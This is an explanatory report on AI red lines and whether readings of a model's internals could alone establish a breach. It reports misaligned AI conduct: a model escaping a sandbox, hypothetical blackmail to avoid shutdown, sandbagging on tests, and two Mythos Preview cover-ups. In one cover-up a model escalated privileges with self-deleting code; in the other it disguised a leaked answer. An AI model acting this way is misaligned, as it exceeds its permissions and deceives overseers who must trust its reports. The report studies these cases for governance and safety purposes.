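# Can evidence from inside an AI model alone prove that a red line was crossed?

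## AI red lines and evidence from inside a model

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on something an AI system does or is, or on something its developer does. Examples would be a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and a ban on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Scientists, campaigners and many governments want states to agree on such prohibitions internationally and to set up an institution to check compliance.

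Researchers have learned to read part of what happens inside an AI model as it works, though the readings are sometimes wrong. Under any future agreement, these readings could lead an inspector to suspect a model of something forbidden before it has done anything forbidden. Whether the readings alone could justify a formal decision that a state or a company broke the rules depends partly on the science and partly on the consequences of such a decision.

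### Who is asking for red lines

In September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state and winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award for computing. The signatories ask governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They give examples but do not endorse a specific list, and they leave the exact wording to scientists and diplomats.

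One proposed red line would prohibit developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. This prohibition concerns a property of the system rather than its conduct, and a system can have that property even if nobody ever tries to shut it down. Evidence from inside a model matters most for prohibitions of this kind, because there may be no act to observe.

The organisers accept that no single global authority for AI exists. To enforce red lines, they would combine a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This report uses *inspecting body* to mean any institution that an agreement assigns to examine models and report on compliance.

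Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also called for red lines on 7 September 2026. In *HRC 63* (2026), his opening statement to that month's session of the Human Rights Council, he said that the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should at a minimum unite around agreed red lines, with independent verification. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers so that they will not turn it off. An escape has already happened. As Stanciuc (2026) recalled in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escape and blackmail are both actions, so an inspector could hope to find traces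 of them in computer logs or messages without needing to examine the model's insides.

### Where the diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI red lines exists, and no international body has the authority to find that someone has crossed one. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants the framework within a year, with independent oversight. The news agency AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), judged international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

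The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a framework could include red lines, but it need not. His reported remarks on it concern risk management and oversight, a looser request than Türk's. The Global Call's deadline is the end of December, and on this evidence governments will miss it.

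Some groups of states have moved further than the UN as a whole. In September more than 20 national leaders called for mandatory safety testing and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China, home to the developers of most of those models, did not take part. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the US government sees no need for global controls, while the Chinese government does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

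On 9 November France gathered signatures for a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron put the number of heads of state and government at 18. The companies promise mechanisms to shut down their own models, and all the signatories promise to work on common methods of evaluation. They set no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories also see value in sharing information about "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could plausibly include a worrying reading from inside a model. They do not say whether such a reading would count, or what anyone who received one should do.

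The EU's AI Act bans certain applications within the Union, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets human rights obligations for the states that join it. Binding law is scarcer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviewed the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no leading developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

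Readings from inside a model are mostly evidence about what the model is like, but most existing bans concern what people do with it. Even where a ban does fit such evidence, the evaluators could usually only write a report. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it doesn't show what the two leading AI powers could do with the evidence.

### Reading a model from the inside

The models in question are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long chain of arithmetic. A model's *weights* are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. If someone asks whether Lyon is the capital of France, the model computes thousands of activations for each word at every stage of the calculation,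 and many of them would be different if the question named Paris instead.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its activations for any input. Ordinary chatbot users see neither the weights nor the activations. Unless the developer has published the weights, an inspecting body depends on the developer or the developer's government for access.

A single activation rarely means much to a human reader, so researchers look for patterns across many. A *probe* is a classifier trained on activations to detect something. To build one for falsehood, researchers might run a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones through a model, record the activations each time, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In the simplest kind of probe the formula is a weighted sum,

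score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are activations and the fitting procedure chooses the w's and b. The probe flags a sentence when its score passes a threshold. A person sets that threshold, and a lower one catches more false sentences at the price of flagging more true ones. How often real probes err is a matter of measurement, and the answer varies a good deal with the setting.

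Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what someone thought to look for. *Learned features* are recurring patterns that a second program finds in a large collection of activations without using labels. The program looks for patterns that can roughly rebuild each set of activations when only a few are combined. Researchers then check which texts bring out a given pattern. If it is strong in passages about bridges and weak elsewhere, they may call it a bridge feature. The name is their interpretation, and someone else could propose a different one after reading the same passages.

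*Steering* means deliberately changing the activations during the calculation. A researcher who turns up the bridge feature while the model answers the question about soup may get a recipe with bridges in it.

A *causal test* uses steering, or another deliberate change to an internal state, as an experiment. The researcher predicts how the change will affect the model's behaviour, then makes the change and observes the result. If the model relies on the pattern the falsehood probe picks out when judging sentences, then pushing the activations towards "false" while the model reads "Paris is the capital of France" should lead it to reject the sentence. An equally strong push in a random direction should not. Without such a test, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about truth, not that the model uses it.

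### What counts as internal evidence, and what "alone" means

Internal-state evidence comes from a model's weights or activations. Behavioural evidence comes from its outputs and actions, in tests or in use. Most evidence clearly belongs to one category, but written reasoning is harder to classify. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often in a passage that the user never sees. The model uses this text to produce its answer, so the text is part of the calculation. But it is also an output, and it can omit or misstate what led to the answer. This report therefore counts written reasoning as behavioural evidence. If a model writes that it will conceal its aim from the testers, the inspecting body can open a case based on that output, without evidence from a probe.

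Causal tests are hard to classify because their results appear as behaviour. A steered model might say something alarming, but only after a researcher has altered its activations. The result belongs with the internal-state evidence because it shows what an internal state does. It does not prove that the unaltered model would ever say the same thing.

Internal-state evidence stands *alone* when nothing else incriminates the model: no harmful act, no test result, and no developer document, such as a training record or an email in which an engineer admits to the problem. It still stands alone if other evidence favours the model, or if the inspecting body relies on what it knows about its instruments, such as how well a probe performed on other models. A court may similarly hear how reliable a breath test is before it considers a driver's result.

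This definition is narrow and excludes many real cases. Inspectors would often respond to a flag from a probe by looking for other evidence, and they might find some. The narrow case still matters because if a rule lets internal readings settle a case by themselves, a state can face a formal accusation with no act to explain. Without any such rule, a model that hides its intentions well enough can't be found in breach until it acts on them.

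### Three possible responses

People who argue about whether internal evidence is enough often have different consequences in mind. The most serious is a *breach finding*, a formal decision by an authorised body that someone crossed a red line, with consequences for the state or developer responsible, such as fines, trade restrictions or an order to withdraw the model permanently. An *interim measure* is a temporary restriction, such as a pause in deployment, that applies without a breach finding while inspectors establish the facts. An *order to investigate* requires the developer to open the model to closer examination or run particular tests, and the model can stay in use while this happens.

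A body could issue all three in turn, or stop after the first order. A mistake does more harm with some than with others, though they are harder to rank than they seem. A mistaken breach finding labels an innocent state a violator. A mistaken order to investigate takes up staff time and may expose trade secrets. A few months off the market could hurt a developer more than a fine would, even though a pause sounds milder than a breach finding. Someone can therefore think a probe is far too unreliable to support a breach finding and still want it to trigger an investigation.

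### A running case

Suppose a red-lines agreement prohibits, among other things, models that hold a hidden goal and would deceive their overseers to protect it. A company in a member state finishes a new model, and the inspecting body receives full access to the weights. Inspectors ask the model, in several hundred wordings, whether it has any undisclosed goal, and it always answers no. The model passes the standard safety tests, and its written reasoning contains nothing odd. Six months of limited use have brought no incidents, and the company's training records look ordinary.

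The staff then run a deception probe that other laboratories developed on earlier models. Its score stays low on plain factual questions, but when the model denies having a hidden goal, the score passes the threshold on almost every wording.

The state's delegation says the probe reacted to something harmless, perhaps just the subject of deception, which comes up in every question. A rival state answers that a model with a hidden goal would produce the same clean record, because a good record would get it deployed. Both explanations fit all the evidence the inspecting body has, and it must now decide what, if anything, it may do about the flag.

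## What different red lines forbid

What the inspecting body may do about the flag depends first on how the agreement words its prohibitions. Suppose the negotiators feared that AI systems would copy themselves onto other people's computers. They could write a red line against this in at least four ways:

- No AI system may copy itself without permission.
- No AI system may be able to copy itself without permission.
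- No AI system may have a tendency to copy itself without permission, for example when it learns that its developer plans to replace it.
- No developer may release an AI system without first showing that it will not copy itself.

A model that has never copied itself may still have broken a ban on being able or inclined to do so, though not a ban on copying itself. A developer who released the model without any tests has failed in a duty to test, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

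A *conduct line* forbids an act, while a *property line* forbids a model from having a certain capability or disposition. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A developer's failure is also conduct, but by people rather than the model.

Existing rules vary just as much. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the risk of losing control of an AI system, no two of which share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, while New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for emergency switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and an EU code bars developers from proceeding in certain circumstances.

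Most prohibitions in their sample concern uses of AI, and the rest concern capabilities or harmful outcomes. They match each type to a form of enforcement: tests before release for capabilities, policing of conduct for uses, and incident reports and liability for outcomes. Their scheme has no separate class for dispositions, where evidence from inside a model would probably matter most.

### Lines that forbid an act

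*AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, describes unacceptable behaviours as actions that AI systems must not take, even to fulfil a legitimate human request. For instance, an AI assistant must not spy on people through their webcams, however useful the footage would be. Other examples include breaking into computer systems and pretending to be human. The paper calls for each prohibited behaviour to be well defined and measurable, and offers the list for discussion without recommending that any of it become law.

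An inspector who examines only weights and activations cannot show that a model did any of these things. Running the model on test questions shows what it computes in response, but not whether it broke into a bank last March. Activations saved during the break-in would be more useful, because an expert could work out from them which words and commands the model produced. But those words and commands are behavioural evidence, even if the expert recovers them from activations.

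An act in the ordinary sense has to reach outside the model's calculation, as an answer, a payment or a command to another program does. One could argue that forming a plan to break in is already an act, since a calculation is an event, but then a model that processes a thriller about a bank robbery would come close to breaking the line. Negotiators who want to forbid plans can write a separate line against them.

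Internal evidence can still matter when a conduct line refers to the purpose of an act. For example, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

Suppose a model working on a long task rents extra servers. The invoice proves that it rented them, but not whether it did so to finish the task or to keep them for something else. A causal test on the model's internals might help decide which. The result would then supply the missing evidence of purpose, but the case would still need the invoice to prove the rental.

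A very slight act can breach a ban on deception. The model in the running case told inspectors several hundred times that it had no undisclosed goal. If it does have one and internally represents its answers as false, those answers may have been lies, which a ban on lying to overseers would cover. The transcript proves that the model gave the answers, but they look innocent, so all the evidence that they were deceptive would have to come from the probe. Internal evidence alone cannot prove a breach of a conduct line, because someone must also prove the act, but a one-word denial is easy to prove.

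### California's definition of deception

When they passed the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, legislators had to decide how much conduct to require before a developer must report its own model. The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve actual harm, such as a death that results from someone stealing a model's weights. The fourth is deception, and it needs no victim. A frontier model has to meet every condition in this table:

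| Words of the statute | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | The model did something deceptive, and the developer was its target. |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" | The deception served to defeat the developer's safeguards. |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | It happened in ordinary operation, or in a test with some other purpose. |
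| "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The way the model did it shows that a catastrophe has become significantly more likely. |

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

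The words "uses" and "manner" both require conduct, so a mere tendency to deceive is not enough. The developer's records should show whether an evaluation was under way, since that is a fact about the model's surroundings. Internal evidence could help most with the words "to subvert". If they refer to the model's purpose, a reading of its internals might help to show that it sent its developer a false report to get round the monitoring rather than by mistake.

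The model in the running case would not meet this definition. It gave its answers to inspectors, not to its developer, and the inspectors were arguably running the kind of evaluation that the law excludes. The exclusion makes sense in a law about reporting, since researchers often provoke models into deception on purpose and would otherwise have to report every success. It also means that deception found by the tests best suited to finding it does not count as this kind of incident.

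SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer would violate the law by failing to report, so even a clear case of deception would not in itself be a violation.

### Failures by the developer

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A reading from inside a model can be important evidence that a developer broke this rule, though the violation is the statement itself. Suppose a company's probe flags a model in May for concealing its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and in June the company announces that its tests found no warning signs. The probe result helps show that the announcement was misleading, even if the flag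 later turns out to be a false alarm.

The scientists in Beijing wanted to put a heavier burden on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from another IDAIS dialogue later in 2024, asked that developers demonstrate this to their domestic authorities.

Under such a rule, an unexplained flag could decide a case even if no one established that the model is deceptive. The authority would only have to conclude that the developer had not shown otherwise. If the developer had already released the model, the breach would be releasing it without an adequate demonstration. How much a flag counts would depend on the standard of proof the developer must meet, and the word "convincingly" leaves whoever applies the rule to set that standard.

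A narrower duty would be for companies to keep promises they have already made. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed-door discussion of red lines among 76 experts from 16 countries, held in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. It recommends that regulators measure whether developers follow their own published safety policies. A company that had promised to pause deployment after a certain internal warning would breach this duty by continuing.

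A developer can fulfil such duties and still produce a dangerous model. Schwab and colleagues observe that prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan mainly prescribe steps to reduce a harm, so a company that takes the steps complies even if the harm follows. A state that wants to forbid dangerous models needs a red line that applies to the model itself.

### Lines that forbid a capability

Several of the Beijing lines concern what a system can do. No system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without people's express approval and help, and none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Likewise, the line on deception rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other lines.

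A model could break this line without ever having misled anyone. It could also break it without trying to mislead, because people can misunderstand it anyway. For example, if its abilities varied erratically between tests, its regulators might misjudge it quite consistently.

Whether a model can consistently mislead its designers or regulators depends partly on who those people are. The same model might mislead one country's regulator and not another's, and it could stop being in breach because the regulator started using a better probe. If inspectors correctly read a hidden goal from the activations, the model has not misled them on that occasion, so the evidence that reveals the goal also counts against the claim that the model can consistently mislead regulators. An accuser could reply that the designers had missed the goal and that misleading designers is enough, but activations cannot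 establish what the designers missed.

Other capabilities also depend on the surroundings. A model needs network access and spare computers to copy itself. IDAIS also proposed that no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Whether a system does so depends on what those people could already do. The World Economic Forum paper notes the same difficulty with its own ban on weapons advice, since what counts as effective advice varies with the user's background knowledge.

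The issue has since become more urgent. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (June 2026) reported a warning from the latest dialogue that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested measuring manipulation with *uplift studies*, controlled comparisons between people working alone and people working with an AI system. The method would also suit weapons advice. A learned feature that responds to texts about nerve agents may show that a model has information about them, but only such a comparison would show whether the model helps novices make more progress.

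Small differences in wording can change which evidence is relevant. One proposal from Athens would ban the deployment of models that "exhibit the capability" for steganographic communication (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text). "Exhibit" suggests that the model must have demonstrated the skill. Another proposal would prohibit any AI system with the capability to launch a nuclear weapon autonomously. That proposal doesn't require a demonstration, but an inspector would learn more from checking what the armed forces have connected the system to than from reading its activations.

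The usual way to prove a capability is to test for it. A model that copies itself in a sealed environment has shown that it can, at least under those conditions. Failure proves less, because a model may recognise the test and perform below its ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) raises this problem. Internal evidence is therefore attractive, because it might reveal an ability that the model has not displayed. The internal state could then be a large part of the breach, although what the model can do would still depend partly on its surroundings.

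Even summaries of these proposals blur the difference between doing something and being able to do it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says the Beijing scientists advocated a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power, but their own statement treats power seeking as an act. A ban on every system that can seek power might well cover any competent AI agent, including those that never try. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes a call at the 2025 Shanghai dialogue for red lines on "actions AI must never take". It also describes a warning that some systems already show both the "capability and propensity", meaning the ability and the disposition, to undermine their creators' control.

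### Lines that forbid a disposition

The agreement in the running case prohibits models that hold a hidden goal and would deceive their overseers to protect it. The word "would" makes this a ban on a disposition. A model does not break it by being able to lie, since a model with that ability may still be honest, as a person may. Nor does a model break it by giving a false answer out of ignorance.

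Actual proposals can mix these categories. The Athens participants listed "Deceptive Behavior Due to Hidden Objectives" among the unacceptable risks. Their description includes conduct (models acting differently when they know that someone is observing them), a capability (the ability to lie and scheme) and something like a disposition (objectives hidden from human operators). A lawyer would have to separate these before an inspector could know what to look for. The participants did not turn this risk into a separate red line. Under loss of control, they discussed more specific bans, such as one on secret coordination between models. The Future Society cautions that even these had notable support rather than full consensus.

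An internal state comes closest to being the breach itself when a red line bans a disposition. If a model would deceive its overseers under certain conditions, something in its weights makes it do so, and is there before those conditions arise. A probe's score is still only evidence that it is there, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

Negotiators could define the disposition by what the model would do, for example mislead its overseers if they tried to change its goal. An inspector would then use evidence from inside the model to predict behaviour in a situation that has not occurred, and the best check might be to create that situation in a test. Negotiators could instead define the disposition by what is inside the model, for example a goal that the weights encode and the model does not disclose. The internal evidence would then be direct evidence of a breach, but someone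 would have to specify which internal patterns amount to a goal.

Either version also needs a threshold, because a model that would deceive its overseers in one conversation out of ten million does, in a sense, have a tendency to deceive. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition in their sample that sets a threshold even for a capability.

Internal evidence could in principle prove that a model has a disposition, if researchers had checked the relevant readings against the behaviour of enough other models. Similarly, chemists can often judge from a crystal's structure whether it will dissolve in water, because other people have dissolved a great many crystals and compared the results with the structures. The Athens participants thought that scientists were still far from understanding the true goals of powerful systems, and that current monitoring tools might not detect a model that behaves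 well in tests while pursuing something else.

### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Athens participants also objected to *secret loyalty*, which they treated as a key feature of unacceptable persuasion and manipulation. A system has a secret loyalty if someone "covertly designed" it to put its provider or deployer ahead of its users. Because of the word "designed", a model's legality would depend partly on what its makers intended. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, similarly makes a chemical's legality depend partly on its intended purpose.

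Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. Chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. A list of banned substances would therefore have forbidden too much or too little. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

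The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and law enforcement. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains to student delegates that any chemical someone intends as a weapon counts as one, even if it isn't on the treaty's lists of chemicals.

According to Chayes, Meselson and Smith's *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, the criterion also applies to tear gas and other riot control agents. Police may hold tear gas to control a riot, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army stocks it for use as a method of warfare.

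Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Nobody can tell the purpose from the chemical itself, because the chlorine in a waterworks is identical to the chlorine in a shell. At another member's request, the OPCW can send inspectors to compare the stock with the declared purpose.

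A town's waterworks needs a fairly predictable amount of chlorine. A stock a hundred times as large suggests another purpose, and it also fails the second condition, whatever the state says about its intentions. A modest stock does not prove innocence, since a state may intend a small amount for an attack, but the accuser would then need other evidence of purpose, such as military orders. Like a law against possession, the ban applies before anyone uses the chemical.

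A red line against secret loyalty also depends on what the people who made the model intended. Readings of the model's internals might show that it steers users towards its maker's products and represents this as something to conceal. They could not show that anyone designed it to do so, because the habit might have come from training on the company's advertising. The nearest equivalent to types and quantities would be the training data. A developer building a neutral adviser would have no obvious reason to include ten thousand examples that reward hidden product recommendations. But training data is evidence from outside the model, so internal evidence alone could not prove a breach of this line.

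Negotiators could forbid secret loyalty however it arose, and then nobody would have to prove that anyone designed it. Internal evidence might be enough for such a property line. Chemical inspectors can find out how much chlorine a waterworks needs, but there is no comparable figure for how strongly a general-purpose model should represent deception, which it must understand to help a novelist or a fraud investigator. Whether a reading could prove that a model has a forbidden property remains open. In the running case, that depends on what the flagged pattern means when a model without a hidden goal answers the same questions.

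## From an internal reading to a claim about deception

The running case starts with a probe score and ends with an accusation that the model has a hidden goal and would deceive its overseers to protect that goal. Getting from the score to the accusation takes four inferences, and each can fail even if the earlier ones are sound.

| Inference | What could break it | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
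| The detector flagged the model, so the model represents deception. | The detector reacted to something else, such as the topic of the question. | Control questions on the same topic, and a second detector that works differently. |
| The model represents deception, so it is trying to deceive. | It is reading about deception, playing a part or steering clear of it. | Causal tests, and checks on what the model believes. |
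| It is trying to deceive now, so it has a standing tendency to deceive. | The prompt or the task produced the attempt. | Readings and behaviour from many unrelated situations. |
| It has the tendency, so it would cause harm. | The deception is trivial or protective, or safeguards would stop it. | Tests in which deception would pay, and facts about how people will use the model. |

An inspector who is 90 percent sure of each of the four inferences, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 percent sure of the accusation, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66. A track record could replace much of this reasoning. If a probe had flagged hundreds of models that later turned out to deceive their overseers, and very few that did not, inspectors could rely on it without knowing exactly what it responds to, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But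 a track record for *strategic deception* (causing a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome) is hard to build, because researchers often cannot tell whether the models in their own experiments were deceiving anyone.

### What set off the detector

A deception detector may respond when a model is only reading a spy novel. Anthropic had to allow for this when it trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff chose learned features for deception, unsafe behaviour and other concepts, and monitored them in samples of training transcripts. They flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. They then discarded groups of transcripts in which the feature had responded for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction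 about it.

The inspectors in the running case can't sort their flags this way, because every question they asked mentions hidden goals. They could add questions on the same subject that they already know the correct answers to, such as whether a character in a story is hiding something. If the probe also flags the model's correct answers to these questions, the subject probably explains the flags.

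They could also try a method that does not require anyone to choose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system, developed at Anthropic, that turns activations into ordinary sentences. They train it in four steps:

1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study and record its activations at one point in the calculation.
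2. A *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of that model, takes in the activations in place of a word and writes a short description of them.
3. A *reconstructor*, which starts as a shortened copy of the model, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts both programs so that the rebuilt activations come closer to the original ones.

The training minimises the reconstruction error,

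error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the rebuilt list, and ‖h − ĥ‖ is the distance between them. The researchers score the result from 0, for a system that does no better than guessing the average activations every time, to 1, for perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description that allows another program to rebuild the activations must contain information about them. But the training objective doesn't penalize false statements, and in principle the two programs could develop a private code. To discourage such a code, the researchers first trained both programs on summaries written by another Claude model. Later they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so there is little sign of a code.

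False statements are a bigger problem. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned, an error researchers call *confabulation*. Descriptions were more reliable about a text's theme than about its details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this by comparing the descriptions with the text. They stress that the results do not cover claims about the model's thinking, where no such comparison is possible. If a verbalizer described the model in the running case as concealing a goal, inspectors would have no text to check that claim against.

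They could run a causal test instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations.

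This steering worked about half the time. The model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some lines were garbled, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description evidently captured something the model uses, though imprecisely.

A second experiment gives some evidence that the edit did more than make the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked for an odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. However, the model's response to the reward was fragile and did not reproduce through its public interface.

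### From a concept to a belief or an aim

Even a complete and accurate list of active concepts would leave out most of what an accuser needs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers adds that a system may take different attitudes to the same statement. For example, a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal.

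In the running case, the concepts of deception, overseers and goals could all be active because the model is planning to mislead the inspectors. These concepts could equally be active because the model represents that it must not mislead the inspectors, or that the inspectors suspect it of doing so.

Probes are better suited to detecting a model's beliefs than its goals. Researchers can train a probe for falsehood because they know which of their example sentences are false, but they have no list of a model's true goals to train on. Chalmers thinks that learned features also capture concepts better than they capture whole statements or attitudes to those statements. The ideal would be a running log of everything a system believes and wants, which Chalmers expected in January 2025 to take decades to achieve.

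A state accused of a breach might reply that machines cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers suggests a way to avoid this dispute. We can say that a thermostat represents a room's temperature and has the goal of changing it, at least in a loose sense, without deciding whether it has a mind. Negotiators could define a model's goals in the same loose sense.

Anyone writing a red line against deception would have to be careful not to define deception too loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving requires an intention and lying requires a belief. A looser definition could call a model deceptive if its answers persistently mislead people, whatever its motives. Inspectors could then decide the matter from the answers and their effects, without looking inside the model.

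If the definition does require a belief, inspectors need a causal test as well as a probe. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. When another group ran a causal test on a probe for truth, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. Levinstein and Herrmann also think a state can be more or less like a belief, so a body that has to answer yes or no would need to set a threshold.

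A model can have information that it does not use. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, as it read clinical cases written by doctors. The probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2 percent, but the model's written answers pointed out only 45.1 percent of the hazards.

The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but that figure comes from subtracting one kind of measure from another. The higher number is the chance that a random hazardous case scores above a random harmless one, while the lower number is the share of hazards found. The gap is plainly large, but 53 points is not a meaningful measure of it.

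Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite the result as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", and warn that understanding a model's internals may not lead to better outputs. The result is also a reason for caution about accusing a model of deception. An inspector who saw that a model's activations registered a dangerous dose, but that its answer didn't mention the danger, might conclude that the model had hidden it from the patient. A simpler explanation is that the information never affected the answer.

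The timing of a reading can help separate these explanations. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer, but not at the words leading up to it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Using a separate method, they traced the answer mainly to a result the model had worked out before calling the tool.

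### Inside a model during a cover-up

Anthropic has examined activations from episodes in which a model hid something. In fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of Mythos Preview took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. A separate automated review of transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found clear cover-ups at a rate below one in a million, and none in the final version.

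Researchers studied the internals in two of these cases. In one, the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by planting it in a configuration file, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for the removal, that it would keep later comparisons of the files tidy. But while the model ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

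In the other case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. The model searched too broadly while fixing an unrelated problem, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active during the search, which supports the view that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure but deliberately widened the margin of error, writing that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

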